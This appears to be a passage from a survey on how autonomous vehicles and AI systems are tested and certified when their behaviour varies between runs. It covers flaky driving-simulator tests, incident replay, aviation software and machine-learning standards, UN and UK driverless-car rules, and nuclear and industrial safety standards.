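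Running 1,000 tests of Pylot once each found 19 in which it came too close to another vehicle. Running each test ten times found 66, but took ten times as much computing. At the single-run rate, 10,000 different tests would have found about 190. Testing new situations is therefore often a better use of computing time when the aim is to find failures, though repeats are better for measuring how often one situation goes wrong. Amini and colleagues also trained software to recognise inconsistent tests from a single run, so that testers can repeat only those.

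In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 scenarios from CARLA's public benchmark ten times each with a newer version of TransFuser. The number of safety violations varied between runs in 40 of the scenarios (31.3%). At one four-way junction, the car crossed safely in one run, hit a red car in another, and got stuck facing the red car in a third. In a fourth run, it got stuck and then pushed through, hitting the red car and a motorcyclist.

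A failure that occurs in one of every 20 runs on average has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs, so the true share of inconsistent scenarios may be higher than 31.3%. Some of the variation was only in how collisions were counted. In one scenario, the car drove through a barrier in every run, but CARLA recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions. Osikowicz and colleagues attribute the variation to the simulator because the network was frozen and they could control its random choices. Neither precaution fixes the order in which a GPU adds numbers, so the network may also have contributed.

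A lighter simulator, MetaDrive, gave identical results in all ten runs of each of 200 scenarios, including every vehicle's path. This shows that a driving simulator can be deterministic, but not that CARLA's scenarios would be repeatable in MetaDrive, because the MetaDrive tests used simpler traffic and a different driving system. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before a main experiment. This takes about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes.

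Another remedy is to run each test in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes the idea that results are more reliable when two simulators agree. The simulators could still agree on a wrong result because both leave out the same thing, such as glare on a wet road.

Complete repeatability can also hide a failure. If a car avoids a cyclist only from certain exact starting positions, a deterministic simulator that always uses those positions will show the same safe pass every time. Testers can vary the starting positions to find the failure and record the seed for each variation so that they can repeat it.

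### Passing for the right reason

The safety engineer Philip Koopman has asked how a tester can know that a vehicle passed for the right reason. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a car that avoids a pedestrian because its random path planner chose a path that missed them. If nine of the planner's ten paths miss the pedestrian, a car that cannot see pedestrians will pass 90% of the time.

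A car may also pass because it has learned the test. Testers can change the scene each time, but Koopman and colleagues point out that the changes must include whatever the car might have memorised. For example, moving a pedestrian tests the planner, but may not reveal that the car recognises only the few pedestrian models in the simulator.

To find out why a car swerved, testers can check whether it detected a pedestrian before it changed course. They can also rerun the test without the pedestrian. If the car takes the same path, the pedestrian probably did not cause the swerve. With a random planner, testers would have to compare many runs with and without the pedestrian.

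Li and colleagues would avoid tests that a car can pass without reacting. If a traffic light is green and the car can drive through at its current speed, a careful car and one that ignores traffic lights would both pass. A better test would turn the light red while the car still has room to stop.

When several responses are acceptable, the tester also needs a rule for judging them, which engineers call a test oracle. A car might avoid a pedestrian by braking, steering or both, so a test that accepts only one path would reject good driving. Koopman and colleagues consider the oracle safety-critical, because a mistake in it could lead testers to approve a dangerous car.

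An oracle can also compare related tests, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, rotating an entire scene on the map should not change whether the car passes the test. According to Li and colleagues, earlier experiments found autopilots that passed a test but failed it after the scene was rotated. This method can expose a fault even when nobody can specify the ideal path, but it will not detect a mistake that the car makes in both versions.

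### Replaying an incident

After a crash, investigators want to reproduce what the software did. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, list determinism as a requirement that makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause. If a system is not fully deterministic, its recorder has to save whatever could make a second run differ:

- the sensor data, with the time at which each reading arrived
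- the messages each module received, and their order
- the software's internal state when the recording began, such as the objects it was already tracking
- random seeds and any clock readings the software used
- the exact software version, network parameters, settings and type of processor

Sensor data alone is not enough to reproduce a planning decision, as 1,000 replays of one Apollo recording showed. But Apollo's planning module is deterministic on its own, so a record of its messages and internal state would let investigators reproduce the decision without repeating the timing of the whole car.

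Recording everything takes a lot of storage. Eight high-definition cameras at 30 frames per second produce about 45 gigabytes of uncompressed video in 30 seconds. Ordinary video compression makes the files much smaller but changes some pixel values, which could alter a neural network's output. Saving the network's original output as well lets investigators check whether the replay matches.

Software can also control the order of events while it records. Chance and colleagues describe rr, a debugging tool developed at Mozilla to catch tests that fail only occasionally. It runs all of a program's threads on one processor core, so they cannot change shared memory at the same time. Using only one core would probably make a driving system too slow for the road. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that tools for testing LLM-based software agents still offer limited support for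 controlling, recording or replaying random elements.

An exact replay shows what the software did, but not what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. Once the simulated car leaves its original path, the recorded camera images no longer match its position, and other drivers might have reacted differently. Investigators then need a simulator and a model of those drivers, so the result is an estimate.

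If engineers can reproduce a crash only sometimes, finding its cause takes many runs. Delta debugging normally removes parts of a failing test one at a time and checks whether the test still fails. Suppose a simulated crash occurs in one run out of five. If engineers remove a parked lorry and the next run passes, the lorry may be irrelevant, because 80% of runs passed with the lorry there. They would need 14 passes in a row to be 95% confident that removing it had reduced the crash rate. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adapts the method to such cases, using a lift dispatcher with a randomised algorithm and a mobile robot whose timing varies between runs.

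## What aviation certification requires

Flight tests alone cannot show that an aircraft system fails as rarely as authorities require. Certification therefore also relies on evidence about how engineers designed the system and checked each step of their work. Much of this evidence concerns consistency and timing, though the word "determinism" seldom appears in the rules.

### How a function gets approved

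Suppose a company wants approval for software that warns pilots when they are about to land too fast or too far along a runway to stop before the end. Its engineers start with a safety assessment, in which they ask what would happen if the warning failed to sound, came late or sounded for no reason, and classify each failure by its worst effect. A missing warning might count as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because the crew could still notice the danger.

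The classification limits how often the failure may happen. It also sets an assurance level, from A to E, which determines how much evidence the authority expects. For software, American and European authorities accept the evidence described in DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same guidance as ED-12C.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
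|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition in every decision, showing that each can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as a large loss of safety margin | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
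| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

At level C, engineers might write the requirement "sound the alarm within 0.5 seconds of predicting an overrun" and break it down into more detailed ones. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all of the code back to a requirement. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then check which statements ran. If a statement never ran, a test may be missing, or a programmer may have added code that no requirement calls for.

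DO-178C provides no way to convert a level into a failure rate. Level A software has been through more checks than level C software, but nobody can calculate from those checks that it will fail less than once in a billion hours.

### What DO-178C requires about timing

No objective in DO-178C explicitly requires airborne software to be deterministic. Reviewers must check that the code is accurate and consistent, including its worst-case running time, how it rounds decimal numbers, and whether two tasks could corrupt the same data. Testers run the software on the real computer to look for missed deadlines and badly handled interrupts. Designers must document how the computer schedules its tasks, and they may let urgent tasks interrupt others.

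The flight computer that responds to a sensor at varying times, but always within 42 milliseconds, could therefore pass unless a requirement restricted that variation. In practice, testers need an expected result for each test, which pushes designers towards repeatable software, although the expected result can be a range.

An earlier edition, DO-178B, used the word "deterministic" for the tools that engineers use to write and check software. Only deterministic tools could be qualified, meaning those that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In 2003, the FAA told its staff that people often read this too strictly, and that a tool could count as deterministic if every output it might produce from a given input could be shown to be correct. This test requires bounded predictability, and for most purposes it is more useful than requiring identical outputs.

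### Interference between processor cores

In 2022, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued AMC 20-193, guidance on the delays that arise when processor cores share memory, and the FAA issued a matching document in 2024. Applicants must find the interference channels, which are the ways software on one core can affect software on another. They must then remove or limit the interference and verify the result.

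Suppose a task has a deadline of 40 milliseconds. It takes 25 milliseconds when it runs alone and up to 45 when the other cores are using memory heavily. If engineers restrict how often the other cores can use memory and the worst case falls to 35, the task meets its deadline, though it may still take 26 milliseconds on one run and 34 on the next.

If the processor keeps its programs sufficiently separate, engineers can measure each program's worst case by itself. Otherwise they have to test the programs together in their final configuration. They must also plan for failures inside the processor, for example with a separate device that detects them.

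Neither DO-178C nor AMC 20-193 has an objective that requires determinism by name. DO-297, which covers computers shared by several aircraft functions, defines determinism roughly as the ability to produce a predictable outcome within a specified time and with some repeatability. This definition treats determinism, predictability and punctuality as one property, so an engineer who claims to meet it still has to explain which of them the evidence supports.

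### NATO's exclusion of "non-deterministic flight"

Determinism does appear by name in NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), a standard for fixed-wing military drones based on European rules for small aeroplanes. NATO members adopt the standard through an agreement, STANAG 4671, and its requirements are published as AEP-4671. Its scope clause excludes 16 areas, including "non-deterministic flight", in the sense that flight profiles "are not pre-determined" or the drone's actions are "not predictable to the UA [unmanned aircraft] crew".

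A drone falls outside the standard if it fails either test, because the clause uses "or". The table shows how the clause, read literally, applies to four drones.

| | Crew can predict its actions | Crew cannot predict its actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Profile fixed before flight** | Photographs fields along a stored route. Covered. | Has two stored routes home and picks one from a wind reading that the crew cannot see. Excluded. |
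| **Profile not fixed before flight** | Plans its own way around storms and shows the crew each new path a minute ahead. Excluded. | Plans its own way around storms and shows the crew nothing. Excluded. |

Neither test measures ideal determinism. The storm-avoiding drone would be excluded even if its planner always gave the same path for the same weather data, because nobody fixed the path before take-off. A drone following a stored route with a random wobble of a few centimetres would be covered, since the wobble would not matter to a crew.

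The test of what the crew can predict is closer to functional determinism, because it specifies an observer. But NATO does not state how precisely or how far ahead the crew must predict. Almost any drone would pass if the crew had to predict its position to within 10 kilometres over the next second, and none would pass if they had to predict it to within a millimetre over the next hour. The flight profile test has a similar gap. For the aircraft sent to search a valley and return by noon, the area and return time are fixed in advance but the track is not.

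Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) accepts the NATO standard as a basis for approval, with additions. In DASA's *Certified Category UAS*, the observers are the remote pilot and air traffic control, rather than the crew alone. This could change the result for the storm-avoiding drone, because its pilot may have the new path on a screen while the controller sees only a radar position.

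DASA also does not exclude a drone from the standard just because it responds automatically. The standard covers what a drone does in an emergency, such as after losing its radio link, because that behaviour is predictable and engineers have generally programmed it for each mission.

### An exclusion is not a limit

NATO's scope clause lists non-deterministic flight alongside supersonic flight, noise, and crew training. NATO expects the authority that certifies the drone to deal with these areas separately, and lets it add conditions where it needs a technical assessment. The clause does not ban non-deterministic flight or declare it unsafe.

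An applicant with a storm-avoiding drone can still use the standard for the wings, the wiring and much else, but it has no criteria for the planner's behaviour and no permitted amount of variation. DASA requires the applicant to identify suitable design requirements and propose them for approval. These need to cover only the aspects of non-deterministic operation that could directly harm airworthiness. For example, a drone that randomly chose which field to photograph first might need no extra requirements if every order were equally safe.

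The exclusion can also work against safety. A drone that turns to avoid an unexpected aircraft leaves its planned profile, which a literal reader could call non-deterministic flight. NATO treats collision avoidance as a separate excluded area, although any installed avoidance equipment must still meet the standard's general requirements for installed equipment.

### Where machine learning breaks the chain

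In ordinary software, people write the design for other people to read, and they can trace the source code to the requirements it implements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation by the committee writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, contrasts this with training a neural network, which produces a design that people cannot directly understand or trace in this way. For example, if a network with a million parameters finds runways in camera images, no group of those parameters corresponds to the requirement "detect the runway edge".

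Tests that execute every statement in the code are also much less useful for a neural network. The network runs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph may execute all of its code. Engineers would learn almost nothing from that test about how the network will handle the next photograph.

SAE, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE set up the committee in 2019. Its first task was to examine why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI, as SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* puts it. The committee's presentation lists traceability and human understanding as the difficulties but does not mention nondeterminism.

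By contrast, EUROCAE's web page *WG-114*, which covers the European half of the committee, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That fits training, which usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs can produce different networks. It is misleading for a frozen network, whose output for a given input need not vary from run to run. The committee's presentation treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect.

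### ED-324 and its cautious start

The new standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Under the August 2025 draft, developers could use it for aircraft and air traffic systems, but only with models that are trained by supervised learning and do not change in service, and not for software above level C. The level limit would exclude a network that controlled an airliner's elevators but might allow one that warned of a runway overrun.

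In supervised training, each example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph with the runway edges marked, so engineers can count the network's errors on examples it has never seen. The network is trained before service and then frozen, so engineers test the same version that flies. SAE International and EUROCAE present both restrictions as ways to limit risk while the methods are new. The ceiling at level C limits the harm if the methods miss a problem.

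Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, is harder to check in this way because there may be no list of right answers and each action changes the situations that follow. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second edition, and EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of it for June 2027.

The draft comes close to the idea of permissible variation. The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". An applicant could thus argue that a network may be wrong a certain share of the time, provided the rest of the system can handle the errors. Each product's safety assessment would have to set that share.

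In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026, so applicants do not yet have a finished standard to follow.

### EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07

EASA has proposed its own detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it published on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It says they respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.

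EASA sorts AI by the relationship between the system and the person using it. The table uses the four levels in EASA (2026), a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific.

| Level | Role of the AI | In NPA 2025-07? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | No |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Yes |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Yes |
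| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | No |

The proposal also excludes systems that could cause a catastrophic failure and systems that learn in service, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone pilots. If that summary is right, EASA's scope is wider than that of ED-324, which stops at level C. A system with "hazardous" failures could then fall within EASA's rules but outside the industry standard for meeting them.

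A fully autonomous aircraft, whose unpredictability causes the most concern, would be at level 3 and so outside the proposal. EASA (2026) began to address such systems in June with a draft concept paper that also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. A concept paper is non-binding guidance.

### What EASA asks for instead of determinism

The proposal's technical ideas come largely from a concept paper that EASA issued in March 2024 as a basis for later rules. The paper includes guidance on five properties relevant to how much a system's behaviour may vary.

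| Property | What the applicant has to show | Example for a camera system that finds runways |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output | A little more haze hardly moves the estimated runway edge |
| Robustness | The system still performs in adverse conditions | It copes with a low sun or a dirty lens |
| Generalisation | Performance carries over to new data from the same operating conditions | It finds runways that were not in the training images |
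| Explainability | People get the information they need about the output | The pilot can see when the system is unsure |
| Monitoring | Someone will notice if performance declines in service | The airline detects more missed runways after an airport changes its lights |

The concept paper defines the stability of a trained model f with a formula. For inputs x and x′,

if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε.

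An applicant could claim, for example, that changing the brightness of an image by less than 2% moves the estimated runway edge by less than half a metre. A Lipschitz bound is one way to prove such a limit on variation. EASA gives no general values for the input limit δ and the output limit ε, so the applicant has to justify them based on what the aircraft needs.

Generalisation is about average performance. Suppose a frozen network misses the runway in 2% of 10,000 independent test images. With 95% confidence, its true miss rate in the same conditions is at most

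0.02 + √(ln 20/(2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2%. A pilot cannot tell from this figure whether the network will miss the runway on the next approach. Nor does it apply if the aircraft flies somewhere unlike the places in the test images.

None of the five properties requires a system to give the same output every time. In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its stated operating conditions, not that it is deterministic or predictable. EASA also asks how operators will detect "unexpected behaviour" after the system enters service.

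An early EASA list of the challenges of machine learning included a "lack of predictability and explainability". EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) instead lists "limits to human comprehension" of how the software behaves. The newer phrase is more accurate for a frozen network, because engineers can predict its behavior by running a copy. But it makes it easier to overlook that a pilot, who has no copy to run, may be unable to predict what the network will do.

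### When the European rules will arrive

The comment period for NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The text could therefore still change.

The proposal is also only half of the planned framework. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal would link the general requirements to existing aviation rules. EASA had planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared by September. Until it does, applicants can read the general specifications but not the details of how they will apply to systems such as an airliner's flight controls or an air traffic control centre.

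### Learned and learning AI in the United States

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan rather than a set of rules. It distinguishes learned AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can test and approve a version of learned AI much as they would other software. With learning AI, they would have to keep showing that the system is safe as it changes.

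Learning AI also conflicts with how authorities approve aircraft. A type certificate covers one design, and every aircraft built under it must match that design. If a hundred aircraft each learned from their own flights, soon none might match the version the authority examined. Retraining on the ground avoids this problem because the airline can submit each new frozen network for approval as learned AI.

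An applicant can learn little from the FAA's distinction about variation within a learned system. A frozen network that draws random numbers on every flight counts as learned AI even though its output varies. The FAA wants to introduce AI gradually, starting where a failure would do little harm and gaining experience before moving to more critical uses.

### A network that looks for other aircraft

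EASA issued a special condition for small aeroplanes in April 2022, after companies proposed including neural networks in aircraft systems. A special condition adds requirements where the ordinary rules do not cover a new technology. This one made the guidance in EASA's first concept paper mandatory for any project to which EASA applied it.

One proposed use is traffic detection, in which a network examines camera images for other aircraft and alerts the pilot. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reported that the first approvals might be for runway overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. However, EASA's September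 2026 paper names no certified AI system.

Traffic detection is a cautious place to start because the pilot can still look out of the window and still decides what to do. If the network misses an aircraft, the pilot is usually no worse off than without the network, unless they have come to rely on it. A system that turned the aircraft by itself would need much stronger evidence, because a false detection could put the aircraft on a collision course.

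### How much variation an applicant can justify

Suppose the traffic detector approaches the same light aircraft twice in nearly identical conditions, and detects it at 3.1 kilometres in one run and 2.8 in the other. Whether this variation is acceptable depends on the requirement. If the applicant and the authority have agreed that the pilot needs 20 seconds of warning, and the aircraft are closing at 100 metres per second, the detector must detect the other aircraft at least 2 kilometres away. Both runs meet this requirement, so the difference between them is acceptable.

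Under these rules, a system may therefore vary in any way its requirements leave open. An applicant can learn from the texts how to classify failures, what evidence to collect and which kinds of AI to avoid for now. Aviation's numerical safety targets limit how often a dangerous failure may occur. An applicant whose controller follows an unpredictable path can use the runtime assurance design in ASTM F3269-21.

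The texts do not specify how far two flight paths may differ when the situation looks the same, or how many seconds ahead another pilot should be able to predict a turn. An applicant can still cover such behavior in the safety assessment, for example by treating a turn in the opposite direction from what the other pilot expects as a failure, classifying its effect and writing a requirement that limits it. DO-178C allows this but does not require it, so an applicant may meet every software objective and still have an aircraft whose behavior confuses the people around it.

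EASA recommends that applicants and authorities hold early, non-binding technical discussions, where they could agree on such a requirement. But the resulting project papers are often confidential, so the designers of one aircraft may never learn what limit an authority accepted for an earlier one.

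## What rules for roads, industry, medicine and weapons require

Aviation authorities mostly leave applicants to justify how much a system may vary. US nuclear reviewers instead look for a protection system that gives the same output every time, and British law compares a driverless car with a careful human driver.

Many of the older rules assume that a responsible person can take over, that the machine behaves deterministically so that engineers can test it, and that its working conditions are well defined (Rueß and Burton, 2022, *Safe AI*). All three assumptions are hard to satisfy for a driverless car on a public road. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, reviewed standards in several sectors and found little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty in most of them.

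### ISO 26262 and the missing driver

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for dangerous malfunctions, such as a steering motor that turns by itself. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and for controllability, which is how likely people are to avoid the harm by reacting in time. A hazard is in class C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

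The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, which sets how much evidence the manufacturer needs. A malfunction that could kill someone in everyday driving is level B if it is in C1, level C in C2 and level D in C3. For level D, the standard also sets a target of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours from random hardware faults. It has no equivalent target for software, but recommends design practices such as limiting interrupts and controlling how tasks share the processor, which also make timing more repeatable.

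If a car has no driver, engineers can put every hazard in C3 and work to the higher level. This is cautious but leaves out what the car and the people around it can do to prevent harm. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two replacements for the driver's reaction. "Transferability" measures how reliably the vehicle can hand control to a backup and reach a safe state in time. "Predictability" measures how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behaviour before they must commit to a response.

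Suppose a lorry's designers claim it can pull onto the hard shoulder after a sensor failure. Where the shoulder is blocked, the lorry can only stop in its lane, which is one class worse on a four-class scale. Shinde and colleagues would have the company record that gap and then qualify its claim, test further or keep the lorry off such roads. To judge predictability, they would compare the vehicle's motion with the range of movements that a particular kind of observer, such as a cyclist, might reasonably expect.

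The paper describes controllability in terms of the driver's reactions. ISO 26262 defines it more broadly, since the people who react can also include passengers and people near the vehicle. The paper's predictability measure therefore fits the existing standard better than the paper suggests. The measure is still only a proposal, and three of the paper's six authors work for Torc Robotics, a driverless lorry company. The paper stresses that each company would have to calibrate the thresholds for its own vehicles and roads.

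### Hazards without a malfunction

A camera and its neural network can work as designed and still mistake a white trailer for the sky. If the network is frozen, it may make the same mistake every time. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They fix the known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion that the manufacturer chooses and justifies.

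ISO 21448 therefore requires acceptable risk, and producing the same output each time does not help to meet that requirement. Experts at the 2024 seminar reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues called the standard "notoriously ambiguous" for machine learning. They agreed that safety metrics should give priority to explainability, repeatability and testability, but did not say how repeatable a system should be.

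ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. Developers of a component such as a pedestrian detector must work out what the whole vehicle needs from it, manage the data used to train and test it, and argue that its remaining errors are tolerable. The document does not set an acceptable error rate, so developers must choose one.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case. It lists hazards and engineering problems that the case must address and calls for an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a test that every vehicle must pass. All these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

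### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two parallel sets of rules for self-driving cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, but they differ in legal effect, and neither was yet binding on manufacturers in early October.

The first, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries that belong to a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a collection of the forum's records, shows that 12 parties voted for it on 24 June and three abstained. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give reasons if it cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous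 Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin thought the United States would almost certainly not write it into national law.

The second, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it becomes law in those that accept it, which could happen at the end of January 2027.

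Under the central test, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft it examined. The other requirements are also qualitative. For example, the vehicle must not cause a collision and must respond to relevant objects and events.

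According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Authorities can still audit the company, examine its simulators and order more tests. The car must also store safety-related data, which helps investigators reconstruct an incident even if they cannot reproduce it.

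This approach suits a car whose path varies from run to run. A manufacturer could argue that the car is safe whether it passes a cyclist with 1.6 or 1.9 metres to spare, without having to make every pass identical. But the general test sets no limit on how much two passes may differ. A car that often brakes for no visible reason could still be acceptable on a comparison of crash rates. The draft's ban on unreasonable disruption to traffic might apply to such a car, if the authority judged the braking unreasonable.

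Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected that comparing the system with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In May, the UK proposed guidance asking manufacturers to explain how they apply the careful-driver test. The proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let manufacturers either model a reference driver or specify good driving behaviour directly, so two companies could use different benchmarks.

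### A numerical driver in an older regulation

The UN already has a more exact version of the careful driver in Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula assumes a 0.35-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, the result is 1.35 seconds. The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

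An assessor can test this rule by checking whether the car avoids the collision, regardless of exactly when or how hard it brakes. The rule limits the outcome of one manoeuvre. Regulation No. 185 covers far more situations, and writing a formula for each would present the difficulty that Sifakis described with the list of 28 driving skills.

### European limits on automated parking

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which manufacturers may use when no better criterion applies. By the 3/p rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to support that figure from driving data alone. The target concerns harm, so it does not limit how much a vehicle's behaviour may vary.

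For years, the EU allowed at most 1,500 registrations of each driverless vehicle type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for one use, cars that park themselves. While parking, a car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything on its path ahead or cutting into it. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the smallest road user that the car can detect. The approval authority then sets the pass/fail criteria for tests, which include placing that smallest object behind a curve or near the foot of a ramp.

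These rules let a car take any path through the garage if it keeps its distance and avoids collisions. Its behaviour is bounded, but the manufacturer chooses one of the bounds and the authority decides what counts as a pass, so authorities in two countries could reach different conclusions.

### End-to-end driving and repeatable tests

Some new cars use a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan listed reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of a crash among its concerns about these end-to-end systems in a paper for a UN meeting in October 2026. Japan proposed that regulators first identify the problems and then consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

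The problem already affects driver assistance in Europe. End-to-end systems may not be able to meet some precise limits in the existing rules, and traditional approval tests are designed for vehicles that repeat their behaviour. The EU can exempt new technologies from rules they cannot meet, but the manufacturer must then show an equivalent level of safety by other means.

Regulators also disagree about updates. The UN forum's 2024 recommendations, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), say that AI updates must not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed supervising the manufacturer's AI processes instead, partly to avoid re-approving the model after every update. The Dutch approach would allow faster corrections, but the version on the road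 might differ from any version that an authority had examined.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles for authorising self-driving vehicles. They must write these principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and so that road safety in Great Britain improves. The government aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

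Whether an automated car is safer than a human driver depends on which driver it is compared with. If human drivers cause 100 injury crashes over some distance, and 40 of those involve drink, speeding or a phone, an automated car that causes 80 over the same distance would be safer than the average driver. It would probably still be less safe than a careful driver, who would cause about 60 if careful driving prevented those 40 crashes and no others.

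The Act requires the car to drive legally and with acceptable risk. It does not require the car to respond the same way each time it meets the same situation, and human drivers, who are the benchmark, don't do so either. The Act leaves it to the statement of principles to settle whether a car that rarely crashes but often surprises other drivers would pass the comparison with human drivers.

### Repeatability in nuclear plants

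Nuclear reactors have protection systems that shut them down when measurements such as pressure or temperature cross a limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closer than any of the road regulators to requiring determinism. Its review standard for NuScale's small reactor lists "predictability and repeatability" among the basic principles for digital safety systems. Reviewers check that the same inputs produce the same outputs within defined response times.

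The NRC's guidance on real-time performance, BTP 7-21, warns designers about practices that can make timing vary, such as interrupts, dynamic scheduling and software that acts only when an event occurs. A designer who uses them has to show how the design controls the risk. Evidence includes an analysis of the longest possible response time, a description of how the computer shares its time among tasks, and tests on the real equipment.

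Under DI&C-ISG-04, 2009 guidance on communication between safety computers, each message should have a fixed format and include every value in every cycle, even those that have not changed. A computer that sends 200 values ten times a second therefore sends 2,000 values per second whether the plant is running normally or several pipes have burst. If it sent only the values that had changed, the network would be busiest during an accident, when a late message would do the most damage.

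Such strictness is practical because a protection system has a narrower job than a car on a city street. It reads a known set of sensors, compares them with limits and drops the control rods. The NRC still allows some variation, since a response can arrive at any moment within its time limit. That limit comes from each plant's accident analysis and does not establish how much variation would be acceptable in a robot inspecting the same building.

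In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada jointly published non-binding advice on AI for developers and regulators.

### Safety functions in industry

IEC 61508 is the general standard on which ISO 26262 and many others are based. It covers electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe, such as a valve controller that stops a tank from bursting. Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A function that works continuously at SIL 3 may fail dangerously, on average, once every 10 million to 100 million hours.

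Those figures limit dangerous failures rather than variation in the controller's output. For software, IEC 61508 again relies mostly on recommended methods. From SIL 2 upwards, the 2010 edition rates two techniques as "not recommended": using AI to correct faults, and software that reconfigures itself while running. This rating is weaker than a ban, but an engineer who uses either technique has to explain why to an assessor.

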